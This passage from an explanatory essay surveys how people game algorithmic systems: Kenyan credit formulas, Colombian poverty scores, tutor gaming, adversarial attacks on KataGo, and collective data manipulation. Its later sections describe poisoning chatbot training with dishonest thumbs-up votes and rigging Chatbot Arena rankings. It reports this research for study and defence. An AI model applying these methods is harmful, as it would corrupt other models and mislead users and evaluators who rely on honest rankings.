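Keeping the weight at 1 gives an error of 0.5. The best weight, 0.68, reduces the error to 0.21. The lower weight uses less of the real information in the behaviour, but it also reduces the effect of differences in gaming ability.

Retraining on gamed data would bring her most of the way. The weight would settle at 0.77, with an error of 0.23. It stops too high because each retraining treats people's behaviour as fixed, when a lower weight would make them game less. Frankel and Kartik call the further reduction in weight "flattening" in *Improving Information*. Retraining can also go much worse. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues with three behaviours, it kept swinging between two bad formulas.

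Gaming can even help the designer if the people who find it easy are the ones she wants. A lender who wants customers who are good with technology might learn something from an applicant's ability to game the app.

Of the two formulas for income in Kenya, the ordinary one came from LASSO, a standard method that keeps only the most useful predictors.

| Behaviour | Cost of changing it ($c$) | Ordinary formula, cents per action | Robust formula, cents per action |
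|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.48 | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | +0.07 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 0 | −0.12 |

The robust formula keeps most of the weight on calls, which are fairly hard to change, and cuts the weight on sent texts by almost three quarters.

### What disclosure did

Björkegren and colleagues measured the typical gap between what each formula paid people and what it should have paid them, given their true characteristics. Across all the characteristics the app tried to guess, the results were:

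| | Ordinary formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody changed their behaviour | \$3.66 | \$3.74 |
| Hidden | \$3.78 | \$3.71 |
| Disclosed | \$4.64 | \$4.13 |

Disclosure raised the ordinary formula's error by 23% and the robust formula's by 11%, each compared with its own hidden version. The researchers put the loss from disclosing the robust formula at 9.3%, but they compare it with the hidden ordinary formula. That is the right comparison for a company considering replacing a secret ordinary formula with a published robust one.

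Participants who didn't know the formula tended to guess wrong. High earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts than others, but participants who were told only to use their phones like a high earner seem, if anything, to have done the reverse. Across all the formulas, when participants couldn't see the formula, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against what it rewarded. When they could see it, 75% of the changes went in the direction it rewarded. Most of these changes were individually too small to distinguish from chance, so the pattern is only suggestive.

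Even when people could see the formula, they did much less damage than the researchers' model predicted. The error for the disclosed ordinary formula was \$4.64, compared with a predicted \$7.78, possibly because people responded less to deductions than to rewards, while the model treats them alike. Gaming the income formula also paid very little. By the researchers' cost estimates, the ideal response to the ordinary formula would have added about 5 cents to an average weekly payment of \$3.34. Disclosing that formula made no clear difference to its accuracy.

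The robust method needs estimates of what it costs people to change their behavior, and most companies can't run a field experiment to get them. Asking people hypothetical questions is cheaper but inaccurate. In the appendix's survey, the estimated cost of changing the number of texts sent was 3.8, about a hundred times too high. The researchers' model still predicts that an income formula based on the survey would achieve about 80% of the improvement from using the measured costs, but it predicts no improvement for a formula that guessed intelligence.

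Participants could in principle have skewed the measurements of how hard each behavior was to change, because the system did learn from them at that stage. Someone who ignored every offer to send more texts would have made texting look hard to change, so later formulas would have relied on it more. But she would have given up several weeks of payments for an effect diluted among more than a thousand other people.

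### A poverty score and an essay scorer

Colombia's government used a poverty score to decide which households qualified for health insurance and other welfare programmes. Interviewers recorded facts about each household, and a formula turned them into a score. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the distribution of these scores. If everyone had reported honestly, about as many households should have scored just below the eligibility threshold as just above it. Instead, a sharp jump in the number of households appeared exactly at the threshold when the formula was released to local officials.

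Local politicians had already been timing the interviews around elections, which didn't require knowing the formula. But to get a household just past the threshold, an official needs to know how many points each answer is worth. An earlier version of *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* reports that some households had their scores lowered, and that the jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. According to Björkegren and colleagues, the manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. They also quote Camacho and Conover's anecdotal evidence that people hid assets and borrowed or lent children.

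The timing is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, since other things may have changed in the same period. The officials also had an advantage over the phone users in Kenya because they could alter the records, while a phone user had to make the calls. A household that knew the formula but had no connections in the town hall would still have had to deceive an interviewer.

People can sometimes game a scoring system without knowing its formula if they have a good idea of what it counts. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited writers to fool e-rater, an essay-scoring program from the Educational Testing Service (ETS). They identified ways it could misjudge essays if a high-stakes test relied on it alone. In a later summary, Powers and colleagues (2014) report that newer versions flag such essays.

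Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* explains that essay-scoring programs use numerical proxies for good writing. The BABEL Generator software writes nonsense that contains those proxies, and several scoring programs gave its essays high scores. ETS researchers responded with a way to detect BABEL essays. The generator shows that the programs were easy to fool, but a student in an exam would have to produce the same kind of nonsense from memory.

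The Colombian officials and the essay generator both left evidence of gaming. People who know exactly what a rule rewards tend to produce too much of it or just enough of it, and a designer can look for either pattern. Even if she publishes the rule, she has to keep her detector secret.

### Acting on a guess about the assessor

Job applicants often know that an AI will assess them but not what it looks for. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports that people in this position presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than when they expected a human assessor. The research involved more than 13,000 participants, according to the abstract of *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2026).

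PsyPost (2026) describes the belief behind this, which is that machines process facts and numbers purely rationally, with no intuition or emotional intelligence. A program trained to copy the ratings of human recruiters would favour whatever the recruiters favoured, so the belief is a poor guide to it, though it may be true of a program that checks arithmetic. An applicant for a nursing job who plays down her empathy because a machine is reading her application may be hiding her best quality.

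Goergen and colleagues' finding is about how people present themselves, and it doesn't show that anyone gained by it. Even so, the University of St. Gallen, where two of the researchers work, warns that organisations may favour people who present themselves in an "AI-friendly" way over people who suit the job.

A single question can lead people to guess at the rule. Björkegren and colleagues cite an Indonesian study that added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. In a follow-up survey, people who had been asked the question underreported owning a flat-screen television by 16%, apparently to seem less wealthy.

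What a designer discloses therefore matters. New laws require organisations to tell people that an AI is assessing them, which prompts applicants to guess what it evaluates with nothing to go on. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) recommend in a separate article for managers that companies also say what the AI evaluates. This should stop the nurse from hiding her empathy, but it will also give other applicants a reason to claim empathy they don't have, and the Kenyan results suggest that some of them will.

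### When secrecy makes decisions worse

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows that hiding a rule can make the designer's decisions less accurate. People who can't see the rule respond to their own estimate of it. The "price of opacity" is the resulting increase in the designer's errors.

The exam from the pass-mark model illustrates this. Candidates with a true score of 50 or more deserve to pass, and nobody fakes more than ten points. Suppose there is one candidate at each whole score from 0 to 99. The table counts the wrong decisions when the designer discloses the pass mark, and when she hides it and everyone guesses two points too low or too high.

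| Pass mark | Disclosed | Hidden, guess too low | Hidden, guess too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 55 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 60 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

If the pass mark is 50, keeping it secret helps, because undeserving candidates who guess that it is 48 fake a score of 48 and still fail. A pass mark of 60 already allows for faking, so it works only if deserving candidates fake enough to reach it. If they all think the mark is 58, the ten candidates with true scores from 50 to 59 fail.

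Guessing too high does less harm, because most candidates who aim for 62 also clear 60. Only the candidates at 50 and 51 fail, because they believe they can't reach the mark.

The general condition is short. Let $E$ be the share of candidates whose result changes when the designer hides the rule, and let $\varepsilon$ be the share she misjudges when she discloses it. Secrecy can correct at most $\varepsilon$ of her decisions, and every other change turns a right decision into a wrong one. Her error rate therefore rises by at least

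$$(E-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon = E-2\varepsilon$$

Secrecy therefore makes the designer's decisions worse whenever $E > 2\varepsilon$, so the more accurate her rule would be if disclosed, the more likely she is to lose by hiding it. $E$ can be large even when people's guesses about the rule are only slightly wrong. In the example, a guess two points too low changed ten results.

In Kenya, hiding even the robust formula reduced errors. This is consistent with the theory. People differed in how easily they could game the formula, so the robust version still made sizeable errors when disclosed, which secrecy could reduce. The payments also rose gradually with each call or text, whereas a candidate who falls one point short of a pass mark gets nothing.

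### Secrecy as a defence

The Kenyan figures support secrecy, but the experiment made secrets easier to keep than they are in a market. The researchers never gave anyone a hidden formula for a characteristic after showing them a disclosed one, and nobody had a large sum to gain from working out a hidden one.

Real lenders have less protection. Björkegren and colleagues retell a 2015 Bloomberg story about a fraudster who spent several months studying a digital lender's approvals, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. Once he had worked out how the lender made decisions, he took \$30,000 in a single day and disappeared. A company that relies on secrecy may have no warning before a loss like this.

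Companies can't easily disclose a formula to a few customers to test how much its accuracy would suffer, because those customers can tell everyone else. They can instead predict the effect from the cost estimates, which can be measured without publishing the formula. Using the Kenyan training data, the model predicted that moving from a hidden ordinary formula to a disclosed robust one would raise the error by 9.8%, close to the 9.3% measured later. The model was less accurate for the ordinary formula, where it greatly overestimated the damage from disclosure.

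A company that wants to keep its formula secret can still use a robust one in case it leaks. On the Kenyan figures, the robust formula would be 8 cents less accurate if nobody gamed it, but was 51 cents more accurate when people knew the formula. By that rough comparison, the robust formula is the better choice if the chance of a leak is more than about one in eight.

### Disclosure as fairness, and as a way to improve people

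Someone who is refused a loan by a secret formula can't check whether the lender applied it correctly, or find out what to do differently. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them. In practice, some people also learn a secret rule while others don't. In the exam with a pass mark of 60, a candidate with a true score of 55 passes if a well-connected friend tells her the pass mark, and fails if she believes a rumour that it is 58. Releasing the Colombian formula to officials created a similar inequality, because politicians could then use it on behalf of voters who didn't have it.

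Another argument for disclosure is that people may respond by becoming what the designer is looking for. If a school announces that an exam will cover algebra, students will study algebra. The Kenyan experiment couldn't have found this benefit, because making more phone calls to game an app doesn't make anyone richer. Björkegren and colleagues say their model leaves out behaviours that cause the outcome. Their 23% and 9.3% are therefore estimates of the loss from disclosure when everything people do in response is wasted effort.

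This suggests disclosing rules when the easiest way to score well is to do what the designer wants, and being more careful when there is an easier way. Lenders don't always know which case they are in. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania that Björkegren and colleagues cite, qualifying for a larger loan was one of the top five reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts. Some of those savers may have become safer borrowers, while others may have briefly borrowed money to raise their balance.

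## Exploits found by trial and error and shared among users

The phone users in Kenya were better at gaming a formula when they could read it. But people can also game a system they barely understand, by trying things and repeating whatever works. Schoolchildren do this with educational software.

### Pupils who guess their way through

A cognitive tutor is a program that sets problems, offers hints and estimates which skills each pupil has. Some pupils type 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until the tutor accepts an answer, or click every box in a multiple-choice question. Others keep asking for help until a hint supplies the answer. One high-school student called this behaviour "sleazing". Baker's *Gaming the System* traces reports of it back to 1973, when computers gave lessons by teletype.

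A pupil can guess until an answer is accepted without knowing how the tutor estimates her skills. She only has to notice that wrong answers carry almost no penalty and a right one lets her move on. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 10, trying the numbers in order takes 5.5 attempts on average.

Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, measured how common gaming was among 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 during a short unit on scatterplots. Observers watched one pupil at a time for 20 seconds, in a fixed order, while pretending to look at someone else. They saw 24% of the pupils gaming at least once, and gaming took up about 3% of the time. The true share of pupils was probably higher, because the observers watched each pupil only about eight times and would have missed 43% of pupils who gamed a tenth of the time. *Why Students Engage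 in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* gives a range of 10–40% of students across the systems researchers had studied.

The pupils who gamed most learned much less:

| Pupils | Number | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed often | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming | 53 | 49% | 78% |
| Never seen gaming, with equally low first scores | 24 | 7% | 68% |

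The last row is the fairest comparison for the frequent gamers. The 24-point gap is large but was only marginally significant, because there were just eight frequent gamers. In the four of five classes with complete records, gaming was associated with lower final scores even after Baker and colleagues allowed for earlier knowledge and general achievement. Pupils spent far more time chatting to a neighbour, but that had no significant link with their scores. The link between gaming and lower scores doesn't prove that gaming caused them, since pupils may game the steps they find hardest.

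Guessing can also make the tutor give a pupil more work. Many tutors credit her with a skill only when she gets a step right on the first try, so guessing gets her past the current problem but lowers the estimate of her ability that the tutor learns from her answers. She can still get through the unit if she is patient, because the tutor eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, and teachers sometimes move slow pupils on to the next lesson.

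Designers have tried delaying the hints or leaving out the one that contains the answer. Baker and colleagues warn that students may respond with new tricks, and that such changes could make the tutor worse for the majority, who use hints properly. Laboratory tests of a fix may also be misleading. A colleague told Baker that students in her laboratory stopped gaming the tutor when she asked them to, but he found that students in classrooms typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away.

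### A weakness that a program found and a person used

Pupils can easily find an AI tutor's weakness because they get an answer within seconds and can try again without penalty. Some weaknesses are much harder to find, but easy enough to exploit once found.

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a weakness in KataGo by training a second program, called the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of it. Amateurs and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, none of them had exploited this weakness.

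A Go program plans by searching through possible continuations. When it trains against itself, it can model its opponent as choosing moves the same way it does. The adversary instead used KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies. This gave it a far better model of KataGo than any human player has, although the model left out the search that KataGo runs before each move.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained another adversary, which got KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning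 at above 99% for most of the game. But the adversary lost both its games against Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go.

Kellin Pelrine, another member of the team, then learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. He was one level below the top amateur ranking, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. *Human games*, the team's record of his results, reports that he played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a strong bot based on KataGo, and beat it again after giving it a nine-stone head start. He also won six of nine games against another engine, Leela Zero.

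Pelrine's wins made news in 2023. Mezha.Media, relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that the search for the weakness took more than a million games, but Pelrine said learning to use it was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult". It did take a good player, though. *Champion Model Is No Go* reports that a beginner could not beat KataGo with an earlier adversary's strategy.

Pelrine may have learned something more general than the adversary did. The adversary trained only against KataGo and won 6% of its games against Leela Zero. Nine games are too few for a close comparison, and the settings may have differed. But a person who understands the idea of the ring can adapt it to an opponent that plays differently.

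### How later versions of KataGo fared

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. Later versions defended well against the original adversary, but researchers could train it further against each new version, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) did in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues. A "visit" is one step of KataGo's search, so KataGo plays better with more visits.

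| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games won by an adversary trained to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the fix | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The adversaries differ from row to row, so the table can't show which version was the most robust. It does show that the fix did not remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds in which KataGo trained against an adversary and a new adversary then trained against the updated KataGo. The last adversary still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. Over the nine rounds, the defence took 282 days of computing on one graphics processor and the attacks took 5,114. Blocking a known trick takes little computing, but it doesn't protect much against the next variation.

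The fix made more difference to a human player. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes Pelrine's attempts to copy the newer tricks against the December 2023 version. He failed more than 20 times before one of them worked. Another, which uses a bigger ring, worked on his third attempt even though KataGo was searching more deeply. A third, which gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, worked for him only when KataGo hardly searched at all. So a patch can make an exploit too difficult for most people even if a program can still carry it out.

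KataGo did not learn from the person playing it in any of these games. Pelrine exploited the way it already played, and it learned when the developer added new positions to its training. Some of those positions came from online players who had found their own versions of the ring. Publishing an exploit helps other players use it, but it also helps the developer fix it.

The Go case shows that AI can find a weakness for a person to use, but it is weak evidence that the AI assistants on people's phones can do the same. The adversary was a specially built program that took more than 2,200 days of graphics-processor time to train, and it could query a copy of its target without limit. Someone who wants better music recommendations has no copy of the service to practise on. She could ask a chatbot for ideas, but it might only repeat theories that other users have posted. To find out whether assistants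 help, an experimenter would have to give one to some users of a real system and not to others, then compare what each group gained.

### Pooling theories about a platform

Users of a platform can tell each other what they tried and what happened. The ride-share drivers who logged off together to create a shortage found their theory unusually easy to test, because they could see on their screens whether fares had gone up. Creators who want more people to see their posts have more trouble testing their theories, because view counts vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to what they tried.

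Suppose a creator's posts average 1,000 views, with a standard deviation of 1,000, and a trick raises that average by 10%. To distinguish those 100 extra views from chance, she would need about 800 posts with the trick and 800 without it. At one post a day, this would take more than four years. Two hundred similar creators who shared their figures could collect the same amount of data in eight days.

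People who pool their theories rarely keep such records, though, and are more likely to share success stories. Suppose one post in 20 does unusually well by luck. If 200 creators each try a useless trick once, about ten will think it worked. If they tell everybody and the rest say nothing, the group will end up more confident of a false theory than any one member would have been alone.

The TikTok readers who promoted marginalised authors were acting on a shared theory of the algorithm, and Fedorova and colleagues cite similar campaigns in support of Black Lives Matter. These cases show that people coordinate around such theories, but they are much weaker evidence that the theories work. A supporter who likes a video can't see whose feed changed as a result, or how many people would have seen the video anyway.

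### How large a group has to be

Moritz Hardt and others introduced a mathematical framework for such campaigns in 2023, under the name algorithmic collective action. A group controls a share $\alpha$ of the data that a company's program learns from. Its members agree on a way to change their data, so the program learns from the mixture

$$\mathcal{P} = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}^{*} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{P}_0$$

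where $\mathcal{P}^{*}$ is the group's altered data and $\mathcal{P}_0$ is everybody else's. One strategy is to plant a signal. Members all add the same feature to their data, along with the label they want the program to associate with it. Afterwards, anyone who displays the feature should get that label.

In an invented example, a website for freelancers has 100,000 profiles, and each owner has chosen a job category. The site trains a program on these profiles to sort new ones automatically. A group wants its friends to appear under "consultant", the best-paid category, so its members choose "consultant" and write "quietly excellent" in their own profiles.

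Let $q$ be the share of other people who also use the phrase, and suppose that they have all chosen one other category. If the program gives every profile with the phrase the category that is most common among such profiles, the group succeeds when

$$\alpha > (1-\alpha)\,q, \quad\text{or}\quad \alpha > \frac{q}{1+q}$$

| Share of other profiles with the phrase | Members needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 50 |
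| 1% | 991 |
| 20% | 16,667 |

So the group only has to outnumber the other people who use its signal, even if it supplies a small share of all the data. Choosing a phrase that hardly anyone uses makes this easy. A real program would also use the rest of the profile, and might fail to learn a pattern that appears in only 50 of 100,000 profiles. An employee might also notice how many consultants' profiles contain the phrase "quietly excellent".

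To carry out the plan, members need to know only that the program learns from profiles and that their phrase is rare, which they can check with a search. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) describes a more ambitious strategy, in which the group chooses data that pushes every training update towards the exact model it wants. For that, the group would need to know a great deal about the model and how each piece of data changes it.

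### What can go wrong for the group

If a fifth of the members misspell the phrase, the group of 50 has to grow to 63. *Sync or Sink* (2025) derives guarantees that allow for such errors and for several groups acting at once. It also cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom's observation that smaller groups with more similar members act together more easily. This favours rare signals, since a small group can plant one.

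Real campaigns are often split into groups with different aims. If another group adopts "quietly excellent" but chooses "designer", the site will probably learn the larger group's category for the phrase, and members of the smaller group will have helped train it to put their friends in the wrong category. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, offer the first theory of several groups acting on the same system, and analyse how the result depends on the groups' sizes and how well their goals match. A follow-up, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), gives guarantees that a group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others, and checks them on programs trained on altered US Census data.

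Members may also want some assurance before they start, because altering their data can expose them to risk. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) points out that earlier guarantees relied on quantities that a group can't observe in practice. It proposes that members pool their data and use it to estimate their chances of success. One of its results implies that larger platforms may be *more* vulnerable, presumably because the same share of a larger platform is more people, who can make better estimates. The dilution argument, that a large platform is safer because each person's data counts for less, still holds for someone acting alone.

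### How the result depends on the learning algorithm

The freelancer example assumed that the program counts every profile equally. Ben-Dov and others (2024) examined how a group's success changes with the learning algorithm. One method they considered, distributionally robust optimisation, is meant to protect minorities by giving extra weight to the kinds of data on which the program does worst.

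That extra weight can also help a group that plants a signal. At first, the program will often be wrong about the group's members, because their chosen category doesn't fit the rest of their profile. If it therefore counts each of them ten times, and 1% of other people use the planted phrase, 100 members would be enough instead of 991. The advantage may shrink as the program learns to classify members as they want and so gives them less extra weight.

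Differential privacy counters such exploits by limiting each person's influence, but the limit loosens for a group. If one person can change the probability of any result by only about 1% ($\varepsilon = 0.01$), 200 people acting together can change it by a factor of up to $e^{200\varepsilon}$, or about 7.4. A real group might achieve much less, but a company can't assume that a system that is safe from each user alone is also safe from 200 users working together.

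### Boosting content for other people

A group can also exploit a recommendation service because the service can't learn everyone's taste in full detail. Fedorova and colleagues model a service that looks for broad patterns in a table of users and their ratings, and discards patterns below a certain strength. If a few people like something that nobody else does, the service may discard their pattern and recommend whatever is popular instead.

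Suppose 100 people each give a popular book a rating of 1, and nine others each give a niche book a rating of 1. In the model, the strength of each pattern (its singular value) is the square root of the number of people, so the strengths are 10 and 3. If the service discards patterns with a strength of 4 or less, it learns nothing about the nine and recommends the popular book to them.

Now 40 of the 100 help by also rating the niche book, at some value $\eta$. The strength of the second pattern rises above 4 once $\eta$ exceeds about 0.58. The service then keeps both patterns and recommends the niche book to the nine people who want it. The 40 helpers still get the popular book as long as $\eta$ is below 1. Above 1, the service treats them as preferring the niche book too. So the helpers should show clear interest in the niche book, but less than in their own favourite.

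Any value between 0.58 and 1 will work for the helpers. But they can't see the service's threshold, and a "like" button doesn't let them choose a value such as 0.7. Fedorova and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds a suitable value if users cooperate and share information. It returns zero when no value is guaranteed to work.

*Altruistic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, an earlier version of the work, emphasises that these strategies help the minority without making other users worse off. By this account the helpers aren't exploiting anyone, although their ratings are insincere. Groups with harmful aims could influence other people's recommendations in the same way, and Fedorova and colleagues suggest using their model to study bots and coordinated negative reviews.

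## Whether raters can steer a chatbot trained on their feedback

Campaigners who plant ratings on a book site change the recommendations some readers see. If they could change a chatbot this way, they might reach everyone who uses it, because a company usually serves one trained model to all its users. Someone who wants a chatbot to favour a political party or promote a stock therefore has a strong motive to rate its answers dishonestly. But she knows much less about how the chatbot learns from her ratings than a listener knows about how a playlist learns from what she plays.

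### From a vote to a changed chatbot

In RLHF, votes change a chatbot through a reward model. The company may filter the votes before using them, and it can collect more votes and train again after releasing the updated chatbot.

Some methods skip the reward model. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns directly from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which companies get free from their users. It keeps track of how far training has changed the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

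$$r(x,y) = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original chatbot and $\pi_\theta$ the probability now, so $r$ is 0.69 if the answer has become twice as likely. Training then reduces the average of

$$1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,[\,r(x,y)-z_0\,]\big)$$

where $f$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve of the logistic model, $z_0$ measures how far the chatbot has drifted overall, and $\beta$ is a setting that the company chooses. A thumbs-up makes the answer more likely and a thumbs-down makes it less likely. A vote pulls hardest when $r$ equals $z_0$. By the time $\beta(r-z_0)$ reaches 3, a thumbs-up has only about 18% of that pull, so piling up votes for the same answer brings diminishing returns.

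The rater can't see other people's votes or the company's filters. She also can't write the answers and can only reward the ones the chatbot gives. But she chooses the prompts, and a prompt can get a chatbot to say many things it wouldn't say otherwise.

### Teaching a chatbot something false

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could exploit a chatbot's training on user feedback. They simulated a user who could only write prompts and vote on the responses, and who voted for false statements, such as the claim that an invented animal called a "wag" exists. They mixed these votes with ordinary feedback from a public dataset, trained the small open model Zephyr-7B on the mixture, and then questioned it without the user's prompts.

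| What the dishonest votes promoted | Dishonest votes | How the researchers tested it | False or unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 51–65% (5% before) |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 81% (34% before) |
| False financial news | 100, plus 10,000 ordinary votes | Multiple choice | 73% (34% before) |
| Insecure computer code | 200 of 2,000 | Writing code | 60% |
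| An invented animal or false news | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Open questions | The model went back to its original answers |
| False claims | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open questions | 16% |

In the third row, only 1% of the votes were dishonest. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of dishonest votes matters more than their share. They suggest that the dishonest votes all push the model in one direction on one topic, while the ordinary votes concern other topics and don't counteract them. Hardly anyone else has voted on wags, so mixing in ordinary votes does little to protect the model on that topic. Hillel and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Alexandra Souly and others, who found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data.

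But the attack largely failed on open questions, which are mostly what people ask chatbots. A model that picks a false headline from two options may still answer correctly when asked how the stock market is doing. Insecure code was the exception. The researchers think it is easier to make a model prefer one familiar habit over another than to make it contradict what it has learned. If so, a hostile rater has a better chance of changing which sources a chatbot favours than of making it say that wags exist.

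The effect also depended on the training method. With Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers, the model gave the false answer about 11% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 5% of the time on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those under KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 51%.

It is unclear what this implies for commercial chatbots, because the models were small and companies may have safeguards that outsiders can't test. When the researchers tried their prompts on GPT-5, it produced the requested falsehood 43% of the time. Users can therefore get a much stronger model to write such answers, but the researchers couldn't test whether voting for those answers would change the model. The largest dataset in their experiments also had only about 10,000 votes, and a hundred dishonest votes might have no effect among many millions.

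The attacker needs to understand little about how the model learns. She has to know that the company trains on votes, and that what a model learns from a contrived conversation can affect its behavior in ordinary ones. Someone could copy the trick without knowing even that, but would have trouble improving it. The researchers could retrain their model and test it dozens of times, which a real user can't do.

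### Rigging a leaderboard

Raters can learn much more quickly on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots and votes for the better one. The site then reveals their names, and anyone can look up the ranking. A vote changes the ranking but doesn't directly change a chatbot. However, companies value a high rank. The site also shares conversation data with companies whose unreleased models it tests, to help them improve those models, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy updated in April 2026. Visitors may therefore influence later chatbots.

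A dishonest voter first has to work out which chatbot wrote which answer. Researchers working with the site's developers report in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) that simple software could recognise a chosen chatbot more than 95% of the time. They then used past votes to simulate how many dishonest votes it would take to raise a chatbot's rank.

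| Chatbot | Change in rank | Dishonest votes | Prompts entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The simulated voter needs so many prompts because she votes only when she thinks her favourite has come up, which is rare. A person who entered one prompt a minute for eight hours a day would take about three months to get Gemini to first place. To do it faster, she would need helpers or a bot, so limiting how often people can vote is a useful defence.

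Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a more efficient approach in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. The logistic model fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other chatbots can still help the favourite, for example by lowering a rival's score. In simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes, a few hundred such dishonest votes could improve a chatbot's rank. However, the voter has to recognise every chatbot on the site, not just her favourite.

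In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated similar voting on a set of about 100,000 votes covering 55 chatbots. Dishonest votes equal to less than 2% of the total were often enough to change a chatbot's rank by two or three places. With 10%, some chatbots rose by as many as 20 places. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so 2% would be more than 100,000.

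That seems to conflict with the few hundred votes that Min and colleagues needed. The likely explanation is that chatbots with almost equal scores can swap places after a tiny change. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of chatbots with slightly higher scores best predicted how far dishonest votes could raise a chatbot. The two votes in the study by Huang and colleagues decided which of two versions of GPT-4 came first, and a stronger model judged both votes to be untypical of what users prefer. Replacing the voters with AI judges wouldn't obviously help, since Huang and colleagues found that rankings based on AI judgements were about as fragile.

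The share of votes that are dishonest seems to matter on a leaderboard, whereas the number of dishonest votes mattered more when Hillel and colleagues trained a chatbot. This is probably because every vote on a leaderboard affects the same few dozen scores, so honest votes counteract dishonest ones, which didn't happen with wags.

A rater can also raise a chatbot's rank while voting honestly. Suppose the chatbot is unusually good at Hungarian. If she enters all her prompts in Hungarian and always votes for the answer she thinks is better, the chatbot will win more often than it would with typical prompts. In simulations by Fleisig and colleagues, adding comparisons in Hungarian raised one chatbot from 33rd place to 18th. A filter for insincere votes would not detect this. The researchers suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight.

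### Do real people rig votes?

These rankings changed only in simulations. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard, though a careful attempt might have escaped notice. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes a small test of the live site in October 2024, in which researchers got 100 automated queries past its bot checks. The site's developers have since worked on stronger defences, including logins.

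Elections provide some evidence about real people. The logistic model ranks chatbots by their Borda count, which Kiribati uses in some of its elections. Fleisig and colleagues cite research showing that people there vote insincerely and nominate extra candidates to help a favourite, with some success. Nauru uses a variant that gives a voter's first choice 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. People try the same tactics there, apparently with much less success.

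Fleisig and colleagues adapted Nauru's rule to chatbots. The most places a company could gain by submitting copies of other chatbots fell from 15 to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. The elections also differ from chatbot training in that voters know the rule, know the candidates and see the result. They show that people will game this kind of scoring when they understand it and care about the outcome, which may not be true of someone giving a chatbot's answer a thumbs up or down.

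### Why standard training rewards lying

A designer can try to detect dishonest votes or use a procedure under which raters gain nothing by casting them. Kleine Buening and colleagues examine what such a strategyproof procedure would require.

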